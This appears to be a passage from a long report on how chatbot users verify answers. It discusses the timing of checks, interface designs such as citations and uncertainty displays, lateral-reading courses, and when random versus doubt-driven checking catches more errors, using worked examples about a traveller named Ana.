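Suppose each of the 20 answers builds on all the earlier ones, and Ana corrects any error she catches before moving on. An answer is sound only if no error has slipped through up to that point. With a constant 5% error rate, an average of 6.3 answers are unsound if she checks 30% of answers throughout. The average is 5.9 if her checking falls from 50% to 10%, and 6.7 if it rises from 10% to 50%. She makes the same number of checks in each case, but early checks protect more of the conversation.

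Checking early helps slightly even when errors become more common. If the error rate rises from 2% to 8%, the falling pattern misses more errors than steady checking (0.80 against 0.76) but leaves fewer spoiled answers (5.0 against 5.2). Most real conversations are somewhere between this chain and a list of unrelated questions, so the advantage would usually be smaller.

Catching mistakes early also matters because chatbots may not fully recover from them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested conversations that revealed the requirements gradually, then restated them all in a final message. The restatement raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 93.0 when it got the full instructions at the start. The earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation, which may be why the score didn't fully recover.

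*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes much of the drop to the simulated users, who never correct the model's wrong assumptions. Performance recovered substantially when an added program rewrote users' messages to make their intentions clearer. A real user who corrected a wrong assumption in turn 2 might therefore also prevent some later errors. Early checks would then be more valuable than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that catching one error doesn't change the chance of another.

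Late checks can reveal mistakes made much earlier in a conversation. If Ana compares her final budget with prices on a booking site, she may discover that the chatbot has been using the wrong exchange rate all along. Similarly, programmers test many steps at once when they run finished code. Late checks work best when the result is easy to test and there is still time to fix any mistakes.

Early checks can also mislead users about how reliable a model will be later. In the document tests by Laban, Schnabel and Neville, GPT 5 had preserved 91.5% of the content after two edits and Kimi K2.5 had preserved 91.1%. After 20 edits, GPT 5 had preserved 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 had preserved 64.1%. Someone who checked only the first two edits could not have known which model would do more damage.

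## Which interface designs keep outside checking going?

An interface can make outside checks quicker, show people which answers most need checking, or require people to check an answer, or at least think about it, before they continue. Researchers have tried all of these approaches, mostly with people who were new to the tool and used it only briefly.

The search button in *The Decision to Verify* has the clearest evidence over a whole session, since participants' website visits did not clearly decline. But every participant had the button, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept checking without it.

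### Buttons and warnings beside the answer

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, compared verification buttons with a simple warning. Their 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list of samples, and it replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. There were four versions of the assistant:

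- one with no way to check the reply
- one with a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- one with a verification button that people had to click before they could continue
- one with a verification button that they could ignore

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a university press release, reports on a warning icon and on buttons that offered to check whether evidence supported a chatbot's reply. Nearly half of the people who had the option to verify the reply did so. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, so the warning icon wasn't enough on its own to lower it.

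That is far more than the share of people who click on references in ordinary chatbot answers. But these participants saw only one answer and thought they were testing a product, so they had a reason to try its buttons. In a long conversation, the share could drop from nearly half on the first answer to a very small fraction by the twentieth.

The fall in trust is also hard to interpret. People who chose to click may already have doubted the reply. The compulsory button avoids that problem, but McVerry gives no separate figures for the two buttons. And because the assistant was always wrong, a button that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful as one that helped them tell true from false.

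Liao and Sundar also found that making the assistant more conversational made its false claims more credible to people. They attribute this to people being less likely to think of a conversational assistant as a machine that can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* had a similar effect without clearly reducing website visits, so a chatty style may increase the need for checking without changing how often people check.

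A designer could show search results on the screen instead of offering a button. Huang and Hong, in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, had 15 people judge ChatGPT's answers with and without web search results. Participants recognised about 70% of the wrong answers. The search results didn't consistently make them more accurate, but did make them view the answers more favourably. The study is small, so its findings are only suggestive, but larger experiments on citations have found similar results.

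### Citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. For part of the sample, the researchers used unrelated links taken from other participants' questions.

Citations raised people's trust in an answer, even when the links were random, and one citation raised it as much as five. The researchers found the relevant links by running a web search on the finished answer, so the links could not have improved it.

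Each citation appeared as a bare number, and the web address showed only when someone moved the mouse over it. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. In the other 90%, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one. The 9.8% figure also overstates how often participants checked sources, since reading an address is a much weaker check than reading the page.

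Those 193 checks came from 83 people, who looked at the citations on a little over two of their ten answers on average. They may have picked the answers that seemed doubtful, or they may have looked at the first two, found nothing odd and stopped, as Ana did after three in the earlier example. A breakdown of the checks by question number would help to distinguish these explanations, but Ding and colleagues don't give one.

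People reported less trust in the answers they had checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Answers whose random citations people had inspected averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Just looking at a random citation's address apparently cancelled the extra trust the citation would otherwise have added.

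Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers. This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding, but Kim's study measured whether people followed an answer, while Ding's measured how much they said they trusted it. A source can expose an error only if someone reads it, so for a user who never opens a link, adding one may mainly make the answer look better supported.

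In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) tried to get more people to open the links by changing the chatbot's personality. They had 57 people search for health information with one of two chatbots that differed in warmth and formality. The personality affected how often people used the source pages, and its effect on checking depended on their *health literacy*, roughly how well they can find and understand health information. A tone that encourages one group to check may not work for another, though 57 people is a small sample for such a finding.

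### Showing how uncertain the model is

If people knew which answers were doubtful, they could save their checks for those. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing which answers are doubtful, with 192 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an AI answer, and four of the eight AI answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or use a Google search panel on the same page.

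One group saw a red bar showing a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. A third saw the answer's uncertain words shaded in red. The fourth saw no uncertainty information.

| What the display scored | Opened a link | Searched the web | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
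|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7% | 34.2% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | No clear change | No clear change | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 31.8% | 24.7% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | No clear change | No clear change | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays increased outside checking, and the diagram reduced it. People seem to have used the diagram instead of looking things up. They also reported relying more on the AI, and one participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. But the same model produced both the answer and the scores in the diagram, so relying on those scores is closer to asking a chatbot whether it is sure than to consulting a source.

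The diagram might still have helped if it had directed people's checking towards the wrong answers. People in that group did open links more often when the AI was wrong, but the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures. In the text, the rates are 20.4% for wrong answers and 11.8% for right ones. Since half the answers were wrong, those rates average about 16%, which doesn't fit the 31.8% reported for the whole group. A table gives 36.6% and 20.2%, which fits better. One range in that table extends above 100%, so its figures may count clicks per hundred answers instead of the share of answers with a click.

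With either set of figures, people opened links about 1.75 times as often for wrong answers as for right ones. But in the table, people who saw no uncertainty information also clicked more on wrong answers, although the researchers report no significant difference in that group. So something other than the diagram may have pointed people towards the errors.

The groups didn't differ clearly in accuracy or time taken, so fewer outside checks did no visible harm, perhaps because the checks weren't revealing many errors. The questions were hard enough that one participant, who had searched the web carefully and felt very confident, got only half of them right, the score expected from guessing.

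Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's uncertainty scores with little adjustment, but language models often report high confidence in wrong answers. Some participants noticed that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers and paid less attention to the scores. Scores that tracked errors more closely might have had a different effect.

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. In a pilot study for *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park added "I'm not sure" to some answers. Participants clicked a button to view the source for 70% of those answers, compared with 30% of the others. This is the largest increase in source checks in any of these experiments, but the pilot had only six participants, and they couldn't search elsewhere.

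The pilot's results are also odd in that people accepted almost every unchecked answer with an irrelevant source, but only about 62% of those with a relevant one. They hadn't opened either kind of source, so the two rates should have been similar.

After viewing an irrelevant source, people accepted the answer only 16% of the time. Half of all the answers in the pilot were right, so people probably rejected many correct answers because of a bad link. An answer may still be true when its citation is faulty.

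### Full documents, passages and AI explanations

Once someone decides to check, the interface can affect how long the check takes and how likely it is to reveal an error. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people 15 facts, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another could open the three paragraphs that a search program had matched most closely to the AI's answer by comparing words. The third could open an explanation by a language model. The instructions described this model as a different AI that would check the answer.

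| What people could open | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 84% | about 19% |
| An AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 98% | about 60% |

The last two columns are calculated from the study's overall accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They agree with the researchers' own finding that people with the AI explanation were much worse at recognising errors.

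The overall accuracy scores show little of this, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Someone who accepts nearly every answer still scores well when most are right. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, people with the AI explanation would have scored about 95% and people with the paragraphs about 84%, even though the first group would have missed three times as many errors.

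The cost-benefit rule from earlier in the report gives a fairer comparison. If a missed error wastes 10 minutes, reading the full article is worthwhile when more than about 10% of answers are wrong, and reading the paragraphs when more than about 7% are. The threshold for the AI explanation is also about 10%, because it takes little more than half as long to read as the article but reveals little more than half as many errors. These thresholds leave out the harm of rejecting right answers, which people with the paragraphs did most often.

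Short passages may also be less useful than the full article when an answer draws on several parts of it. Some of the 15 answers were lists or summaries of this kind, such as an article's main finding. For these, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation and somewhat more accurate than people with the short passages, though the second difference was less certain.

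The AI explanation may have done badly partly because of its instructions. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify the answer, and it usually did, even when the answer was wrong. A model told to look for mistakes might catch more of them. But many products offer to explain an answer, and a user who asks for an explanation will probably get a defence of the answer.

These results show how well a check works once someone makes it, but not which design gets more people to check, because the researchers excluded participants who had mostly left the material unopened. Participants rated the work as less demanding with the paragraphs (9.7 on a 20-point scale) or the AI explanation (9.5) than with the full article (11.6). Lower effort should make checks easier to keep up over a long session, but the experiment took 17 minutes on average, which was too short to test that.

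### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* is an interface step that makes users think or answer before they can see or accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or take a "time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. Its forcing steps reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). But people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

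Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a language model. Their 214 participants did writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, in which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Another group considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

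The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and they didn't make the task feel more demanding. Adding the "what if" exercise brought no further benefit and may have been worse than doing one exercise alone. Yet users thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its customers could pick the less effective one.

Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people given AI recommendations assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of forcing step failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need such steps most.

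Most of these steps prompt users to think, but thinking can't supply a fact they don't have. Ana could think at length about whether the castle closes at 10 p.m. and still not know. A question about assumptions might help her indirectly, because if she noticed that the answer assumed summer opening hours, she would have a reason to visit the castle's website. Liao and Sundar's compulsory button is more direct because it makes people carry out a check.

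### Late in a session

A design that gets people to check the first answer may stop working by the thirtieth. The experiments that counted some kind of check varied in how many answers each person saw, and only one reports whether people's behaviour changed as they saw more answers.

| Study | Design | Answers per person | Result by position in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Sundar | Warning icon or verification button | 1 | None possible |
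| *The Decision to Verify* | Search button | 6 | No clear change in website visits |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Uncertainty scores | 8 | Not reported |
| Ding and colleagues | Citations | 10 | Not reported |
| Sohn and colleagues | "I'm not sure" | 40 | Not reported |

An average over the whole session can hide a benefit that wears off. Suppose people normally check 30% of answers, and a new display raises this to 60% on the first question. If the rate then falls evenly back to 30% by the eighth question, the average is 45%. Researchers would report a gain of 15 percentage points, although the display no longer had any effect by the eighth question.

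Warnings seem especially likely to lose their effect, because the same message appears whether the answer is right or wrong. If a chatbot makes one mistake in 20 answers, 19 out of 20 warnings appear with a correct answer. A user who checks and finds nothing wrong learns that she can ignore the message. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the major chatbots already carry a notice saying they can make mistakes, and that users still often accept wrong answers.

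The evidence on written disclaimers is unclear, even without considering the effects of repetition. Degachi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues as showing that disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations didn't change people's trust, while Villavicencio and colleagues cite it as evidence that disclaimers can reduce excessive trust. Liao and Sundar's icon, which people saw once, had no clear effect on its own.

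A prompt could instead appear after a set time. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced reminders in ChatGPT that suggest taking a break during a long session. A break could help someone who is tired, but it would do little for someone who has stopped checking because the last 20 answers all looked right. The reminder also doesn't indicate which answer to look up. None of the experiments in the table tested a prompt that appears after a set time or number of turns.

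Elapsed time may also be the wrong trigger for a reminder to check, because an early mistake can spoil the answers that build on it. In Ana's conversation, the best time for a reminder would be just before other plans start to depend on an answer, such as when she settles her travel dates. A reminder after an hour could come too late, because she might already have booked the hotel and trains.

The evidence for forcing steps has the same gap. According to *AI Watchdog*, the tests that found a benefit mostly used isolated decisions, and nobody appears to have tested forcing steps against manipulative chatbot behaviour in conversations of several turns. A question that makes someone stop and think the first time may get an automatic answer the tenth time, much as people click through cookie notices.

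### Prompts on every answer, or only on some

Constant prompts to check outside sources can be a burden, since people use chatbots to save time. A tool that interrupts every answer could lose users to one that doesn't, and those who stay may start clicking through the prompts without reading them. The usual answer is to reserve prompts for claims that are uncertain or would have serious consequences if wrong.

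We can calculate when that reply works. Suppose Ana gets 100 answers, five of them wrong. As in the earlier examples, each check takes her one minute, and checking catches 80% of errors. If every answer comes with a prompt to check it and she always does, she spends 100 minutes to catch four errors.

Suppose the prompt appears only on answers that the system marks as uncertain. A good marker might flag 60% of the wrong answers and a weak one 30%, with each also flagging 15% of the right answers. The last two columns of the table show how much time Ana gains or loses overall.

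| Answers Ana checks | Checks made | Errors caught | Net minutes if an error costs 10 minutes | Net minutes if an error costs an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 4.0 | −60 | +140 |
| 30 chosen at random | 30 | 1.2 | −18 | +42 |
| Those a good marker flags | 17 | 2.4 | +7 | +127 |
| Those a weak marker flags | 16 | 1.2 | −4 | +56 |

When errors do little harm, the objection to constant prompts is right. Checking everything wastes an hour, and only the good marker saves Ana any time. Even the weak marker is better than checking at random, because it catches as many errors with about half the checks.

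When an error loses her an hour, checking everything is slightly better than relying on the good marker. The marker saves her 83 checks but misses two of the five wrong answers. So if a mistake would have serious consequences, it makes sense for the interface to prompt for a check whether or not the model seems sure.

Selective prompts also carry a risk that the table leaves out. Users may assume that answers without a flag are approved. Ana might previously have looked up a few of those answers on her own, and now she might not. The diagram in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues had a similar effect. It gave people more information about the answer, and they looked at fewer outside sources.

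Prompts based on how serious a mistake would be avoid part of the problem, because they don't depend on detecting the model's errors. Software can recognise that a question is about a flight or a dose of medicine even if the answer is wrong. It will do worse when the consequences depend on the user's plans. In turn 10, Ana asks only when the castle closes, and her question doesn't show that she will arrange her last evening around the reply.

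## Do checking habits last, and can they be taught?

Users can take a checking habit from one chatbot to the next, while an on-screen prompt helps only in products that have one. Most participants in *The Decision to Verify* seemed to arrive with a habit of checking or not checking, since they opened websites on all six questions or on none. Weeks of regular use or a course might strengthen or weaken that habit. Two small studies followed chatbot users for weeks or months, but neither logged visits to outside sources, so they mostly show how people's judgement and confidence changed.

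### Four weeks with a chatbot that checks the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain over four weeks. Each person took part in 40-minute sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Half were fakes made with AI. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged some new items without the chatbot.

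The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could search Google. It gave people evidence and tried to persuade those who were wrong. The researchers had started with 55 items and removed the six that the chatbot misjudged, so participants had little reason to doubt it.

Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy on fake news fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news hardly changed.

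The study can't show that the chatbot caused the drop, because it had no control group that judged the same kind of news for a month without a chatbot. Participants may have put in less effort by the third session, or the later items may have been harder. The gain during each session has better support, because people judged the same items right before and right after the discussion.

Accuracy at the start of each session is a better test of whether people lost a skill than accuracy at the end, because they hadn't yet talked to the chatbot that day. It fell by only 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, which could be due to chance (p = .127). Accuracy at the end of sessions fell more, but people had just discussed each of four items for up to nine rounds, so some of that drop could be due to temporary tiredness.

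Accounts of the study describe the 15.3-point drop in accuracy differently. One version of the paper says it happened "by week 4", and another adds that the comparison is with week 0. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, from MIT News, compares week 4 with "before the study started", which is wrong because participants had already had their first discussions with the chatbot when they gave the week 0 answers. The version for the 2026 CHI conference is more cautious and lists the missing control group among its limitations. The other version doesn't mention it there and concludes that AI "ultimately degrades long-term misinformation detection abilities".

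Rani and colleagues also compared what each participant wrote at week 0 and week 4 about what they had learned and how they had used the chatbot. They classed 14 of the 67 as "Dependency Developers", who had moved from relying on themselves to accepting the AI's guidance. One of them recalled the chatbot stressing that people should compare several sources, and added, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process". A checking habit could weaken in this way even if the user still agrees that checking matters.

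These groups are not very distinct, however. The paper also uses the same remark from the same person as an example of the "Growing Skeptics", eight people who became more critical of the AI. Another 18 came to believe that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes. One had learned to look for a story on several credible sites and to distrust it if only one site carried it.

The chat records don't show a clear loss of curiosity either. Rani and colleagues searched them for phrases such as "you're right" and "are you sure". Their measure of agreement with the chatbot rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over the month. Questioning went from 15.6% in week 0 to 19.9% in week 2 and 17.6% in week 4, ending slightly higher than it began, although they describe it as declining.

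The researchers also looked for chatbot behaviors that might help people later. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do worse on fakes during the discussion (a correlation of -0.18) but better on new ones afterwards (0.29). The researchers therefore advise that chatbots ask more and tell less. But the correlations appear to come from only 48 cases, judging by the counts in the paper, and the researchers coded 21 conversational strategies, so a correlation of 0.29 could easily be a coincidence.

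### Six months of solving problems with AI

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants. People could join or leave between surveys, so a percentage could change because different people answered. In the last survey, one person accounted for more than four percentage points.

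| Share of participants who | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
| Used the internet to solve problems | 100% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Asked other people | 71.4% | 94.4% | 78.3% |
| Used books | 81.0% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Said they could check a solution to a difficult problem | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |

Daily use of AI nearly doubled, but most people kept using other sources too. This fits the rise in website visits that Gholami and colleagues found after people took up chatbots, but people can use a source without checking an answer against it. For hard problems, the most common routine in the last survey was to think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then work on the result. Participants who followed this routine searched before they asked ChatGPT, so they weren't using the search to test its answer, although what they had read might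 have helped them notice a mistake. Only three of the 23 people searched the internet after asking ChatGPT.

The drop to 68.1% in the last row could mean that people were losing the ability to check, or had become more realistic about how hard checking is. Nobody tested the ability itself. Participants also solved four set problems, and their confidence on these rose. On the hardest, which was to maximise a profit under several constraints, the share who said they could prove their solution was correct rose from 66.7% in the first survey to 80.0% in the last.

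The share of people who thought their solution to this problem was correct rose even more, from 63.6% in the first survey to 93.8% in the last. Actual accuracy stayed at about half (50.0%, 46.7% and 47.8%). People may therefore have grown much more confident without getting better, which would give them less reason to check. But the researchers asked only people who had used ChatGPT whether they thought their solution was correct. The 93.8% probably represents 15 people out of 16, while the 47.8% covers all 23 who answered. The paper also gives conflicting accuracy figures for the last survey, 47.8% in one table and 13.0% in another.

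Hümmer and colleagues conclude that checking a solution has become the bottleneck in working with AI, now that producing one is easy. Their data are too limited to establish this, but it would fit the cost-benefit rule, since AI can make an answer easier to get without making it easier to check.

### Lateral reading

People who check information for a living have habits that others might learn. In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 first-year students at Stanford University evaluate websites. They published a shorter version in 2019 as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*.

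In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members and publishes a leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has at most 500 members and broke away from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's website had an official-looking logo and a page describing its work as based on the best research. Participants had up to five minutes per site and could click on anything, open new tabs and search the web.

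The historians and students tended to stay on the website and judge it by its contents and appearance. The fact-checkers left after a quick look and opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*, which means leaving a page or answer to see what independent sources say about it. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name. He read about the group's history on Wikipedia, which cited reports from newspapers and campaign groups, and returned to the article after a minute and 20 seconds.

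The researchers scored each person's conclusions from 0 to 2.

| Group | Average score for the College | Average score for the Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Every fact-checker rated the Academy as more reliable, while most of the students chose the College. Lateral reading probably helped because the people who run a website control its logo and how it describes itself, but not what others publish about them. The comparison can't prove this, since fact-checkers also know more about which sources to trust. Fact-checkers also tend to look over the search results before choosing one (*click restraint*), and a beginner who opens a new tab may not choose as well.

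Students can learn some of these checking strategies. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, compared 271 high-school students who had six 50-minute lessons on them with 228 who had their usual classes. The students who had the lessons improved more at judging whether online content was credible. However, the study tested them on web content and predates ChatGPT.

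Users have to adapt lateral reading somewhat for chatbots. A reader can look up the reputation of a web page's publisher, but knowing that OpenAI made ChatGPT doesn't help Ana, the invented traveller, find out when a castle closes. She has to check the claim itself, ideally with whoever runs the castle. If the chatbot cites a travel site she has never heard of, she can also look up the site, as the fact-checkers did. *ReadProbe* (2023) demonstrated a tool that uses a language model to support lateral reading. Such a tool could save time, but a user who reads only its summary is again relying on a language model.

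### Courses on using chatbots

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French school with pupils aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models work and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised judging replies and improving their questions. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The final analysis compared 76 pupils who had attended with 40 who hadn't.

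Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important details and were likely to produce a poor answer. Pupils from the workshop used the incomplete questions less often than other pupils did (51.5% against 66.7%). When they did use one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for other pupils, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct, and their final answers were modestly better.

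The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The test came after two days, so it can't show whether the habit lasts.

A follow-up question can improve an answer, but the evidence still comes from the chatbot. Clerc and colleagues explicitly excluded checking facts against external sources from both the workshop and the measurements. Their result makes it plausible that a short course could change that kind of checking too, but this would need a separate test.

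Pupils' own ratings of their attitudes and thinking habits did not reliably predict what they did in the test. Courses for adults often depend on such ratings. According to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, the evidence that AI training works for educators comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. To study behaviour instead, they trained 87 university educators, who then built and tested chatbots for their work, and analysed more than 17,000 messages from educators and users over a year and a half. To measure checks made outside the chat, a course would also need browser logs, collected with participants' consent.

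### When searching makes people more wrong

The main objection to teaching people to search is that searching can strengthen a false belief. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on news articles. People who searched online to evaluate a false article became more likely to believe it.

This is a serious problem for advice that simply tells people to check more. A person who has searched may feel they have checked enough and become more confident in the mistake. Such a check has negative value under the cost-benefit rule because it takes time and leaves the person worse informed. Lateral reading can have the same problem, since it usually begins with a search.

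The effect appeared mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. A false story can spread before reliable outlets have written about it, so a search may find mostly sites that repeat it. Researchers call this lack of reliable coverage a *data void*. People who pasted the article's headline or URL into the search engine were more likely to get unreliable results, probably because sites that copy a story also copy its wording.

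Chatbot answers can create the same problem if the model has learned a mistake that is common on the web, because a user who searches to check the answer may find the same mistake. The planted errors in *The Decision to Verify* similarly matched misleading search results.

Search results can also help and harm at once, as in the small study by Huang and Hong. ChatGPT answered 30 true-or-false questions about Alzheimer's disease, getting 28 right and two wrong. With ten Google results beside each answer, participants accepted 77% of the right answers, up from 70% without the results. But they also accepted more of the wrong ones, an average of 1.47 out of two, up from 1.00 (p = .052). They spent 82 seconds on each answer, up from 39.

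Only two of the answers were wrong, so the harm could be specific to those questions. People who explored the links more deeply tended to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while those who looked superficially were more likely to accept errors. This is only a correlation, but it fits Wineburg and McGrew's observation that the fact-checkers' advantage came from choosing good sources as well as from leaving the page.

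All this suggests searching for the question rather than the chatbot's answer. If Ana types "castle open until 10 p.m.", she may find an old blog post or a page about another castle that agrees with the chatbot. If she searches for the castle's opening hours and picks the official site, the wording of her search no longer favours the wrong answer. For a disputed claim, she should read past the first result and find out who published the pages she uses. If she finds only unfamiliar sites repeating the same sentence, she should treat the claim as unconfirmed, no matter how many sites repeat it.

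### Checking five claims out of twenty

Even someone who searches well has to decide what to check. Most people probably look up whatever seems doubtful, but what seems doubtful can change with their mood or how tired they are. Picking claims at random keeps mood and tiredness from affecting the choice.

Suppose a chatbot makes 20 factual claims in a conversation with Ana, and three are false. Before the conversation starts, she draws five numbers between 1 and 20, and she checks the claims with those numbers. The chance that the first claim she checks is true is 17/20. If it is, 16 of the remaining 19 claims are true, and so on. The chance that all five are true is

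17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16 ≈ 0.40

So she has a 60% chance of checking at least one false claim. If each check has an 80% chance of revealing an error, as in the earlier examples, her chance of catching at least one is about 50%.

Whether checking doubtful claims works better depends on how often false claims look doubtful to her. The table assumes she also doubts enough true claims to average five checks.

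| How Ana chooses what to check | Chance of checking at least one false claim | False claims checked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 60% | 0.75 |
| By doubt, if 10% of false claims look doubtful | 27% | 0.30 |
| By doubt, if 25% do | 58% | 0.75 |
| By doubt, if 50% do | 88% | 1.50 |

Checking the claims she doubts works better for Ana than checking claims at random if she notices something odd about more than roughly a quarter of the false ones. She probably would on a subject she knows well. But participants in *The Decision to Verify* were about as likely to open a website for a right answer as for a wrong one, so choosing by doubt would have worked no better for them than choosing at random. And if Ana doubts half of the false claims when she is fresh but only a tenth when she is tired, her chance of checking at least one false claim drops from 88% to 27%. Choosing at random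 still gives her a 60% chance, provided she isn't too tired to do the checks.

Random checks also give a fair idea of how reliable the conversation is. If Ana looks up only suspicious claims, she will probably find more errors among them than among the rest, and may think the chatbot is less reliable than it is. But if five random checks find no errors, the other 15 claims could still include some. Even if three of the 20 claims were false, five random checks would miss all three 40% of the time.

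A caught error is more informative, and Ana could respond by checking everything else. Suppose half of her conversations contain three false claims out of 20, the other half contain none, and her checks never miss an error. If she starts with five random checks and looks up the other 15 claims whenever she finds an error, she makes about 9.5 checks per conversation and catches 0.90 errors on average. If she spread the same total number of checks evenly across conversations, she would catch only 0.71.

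Random checking is much worse at protecting her from a particular mistake. If she checks five of the 20 claims at random, she has only a one-in-four chance of checking the castle's closing time. She should always look up the claims that her bookings or her last evening depend on, and use the random numbers to choose among the rest.
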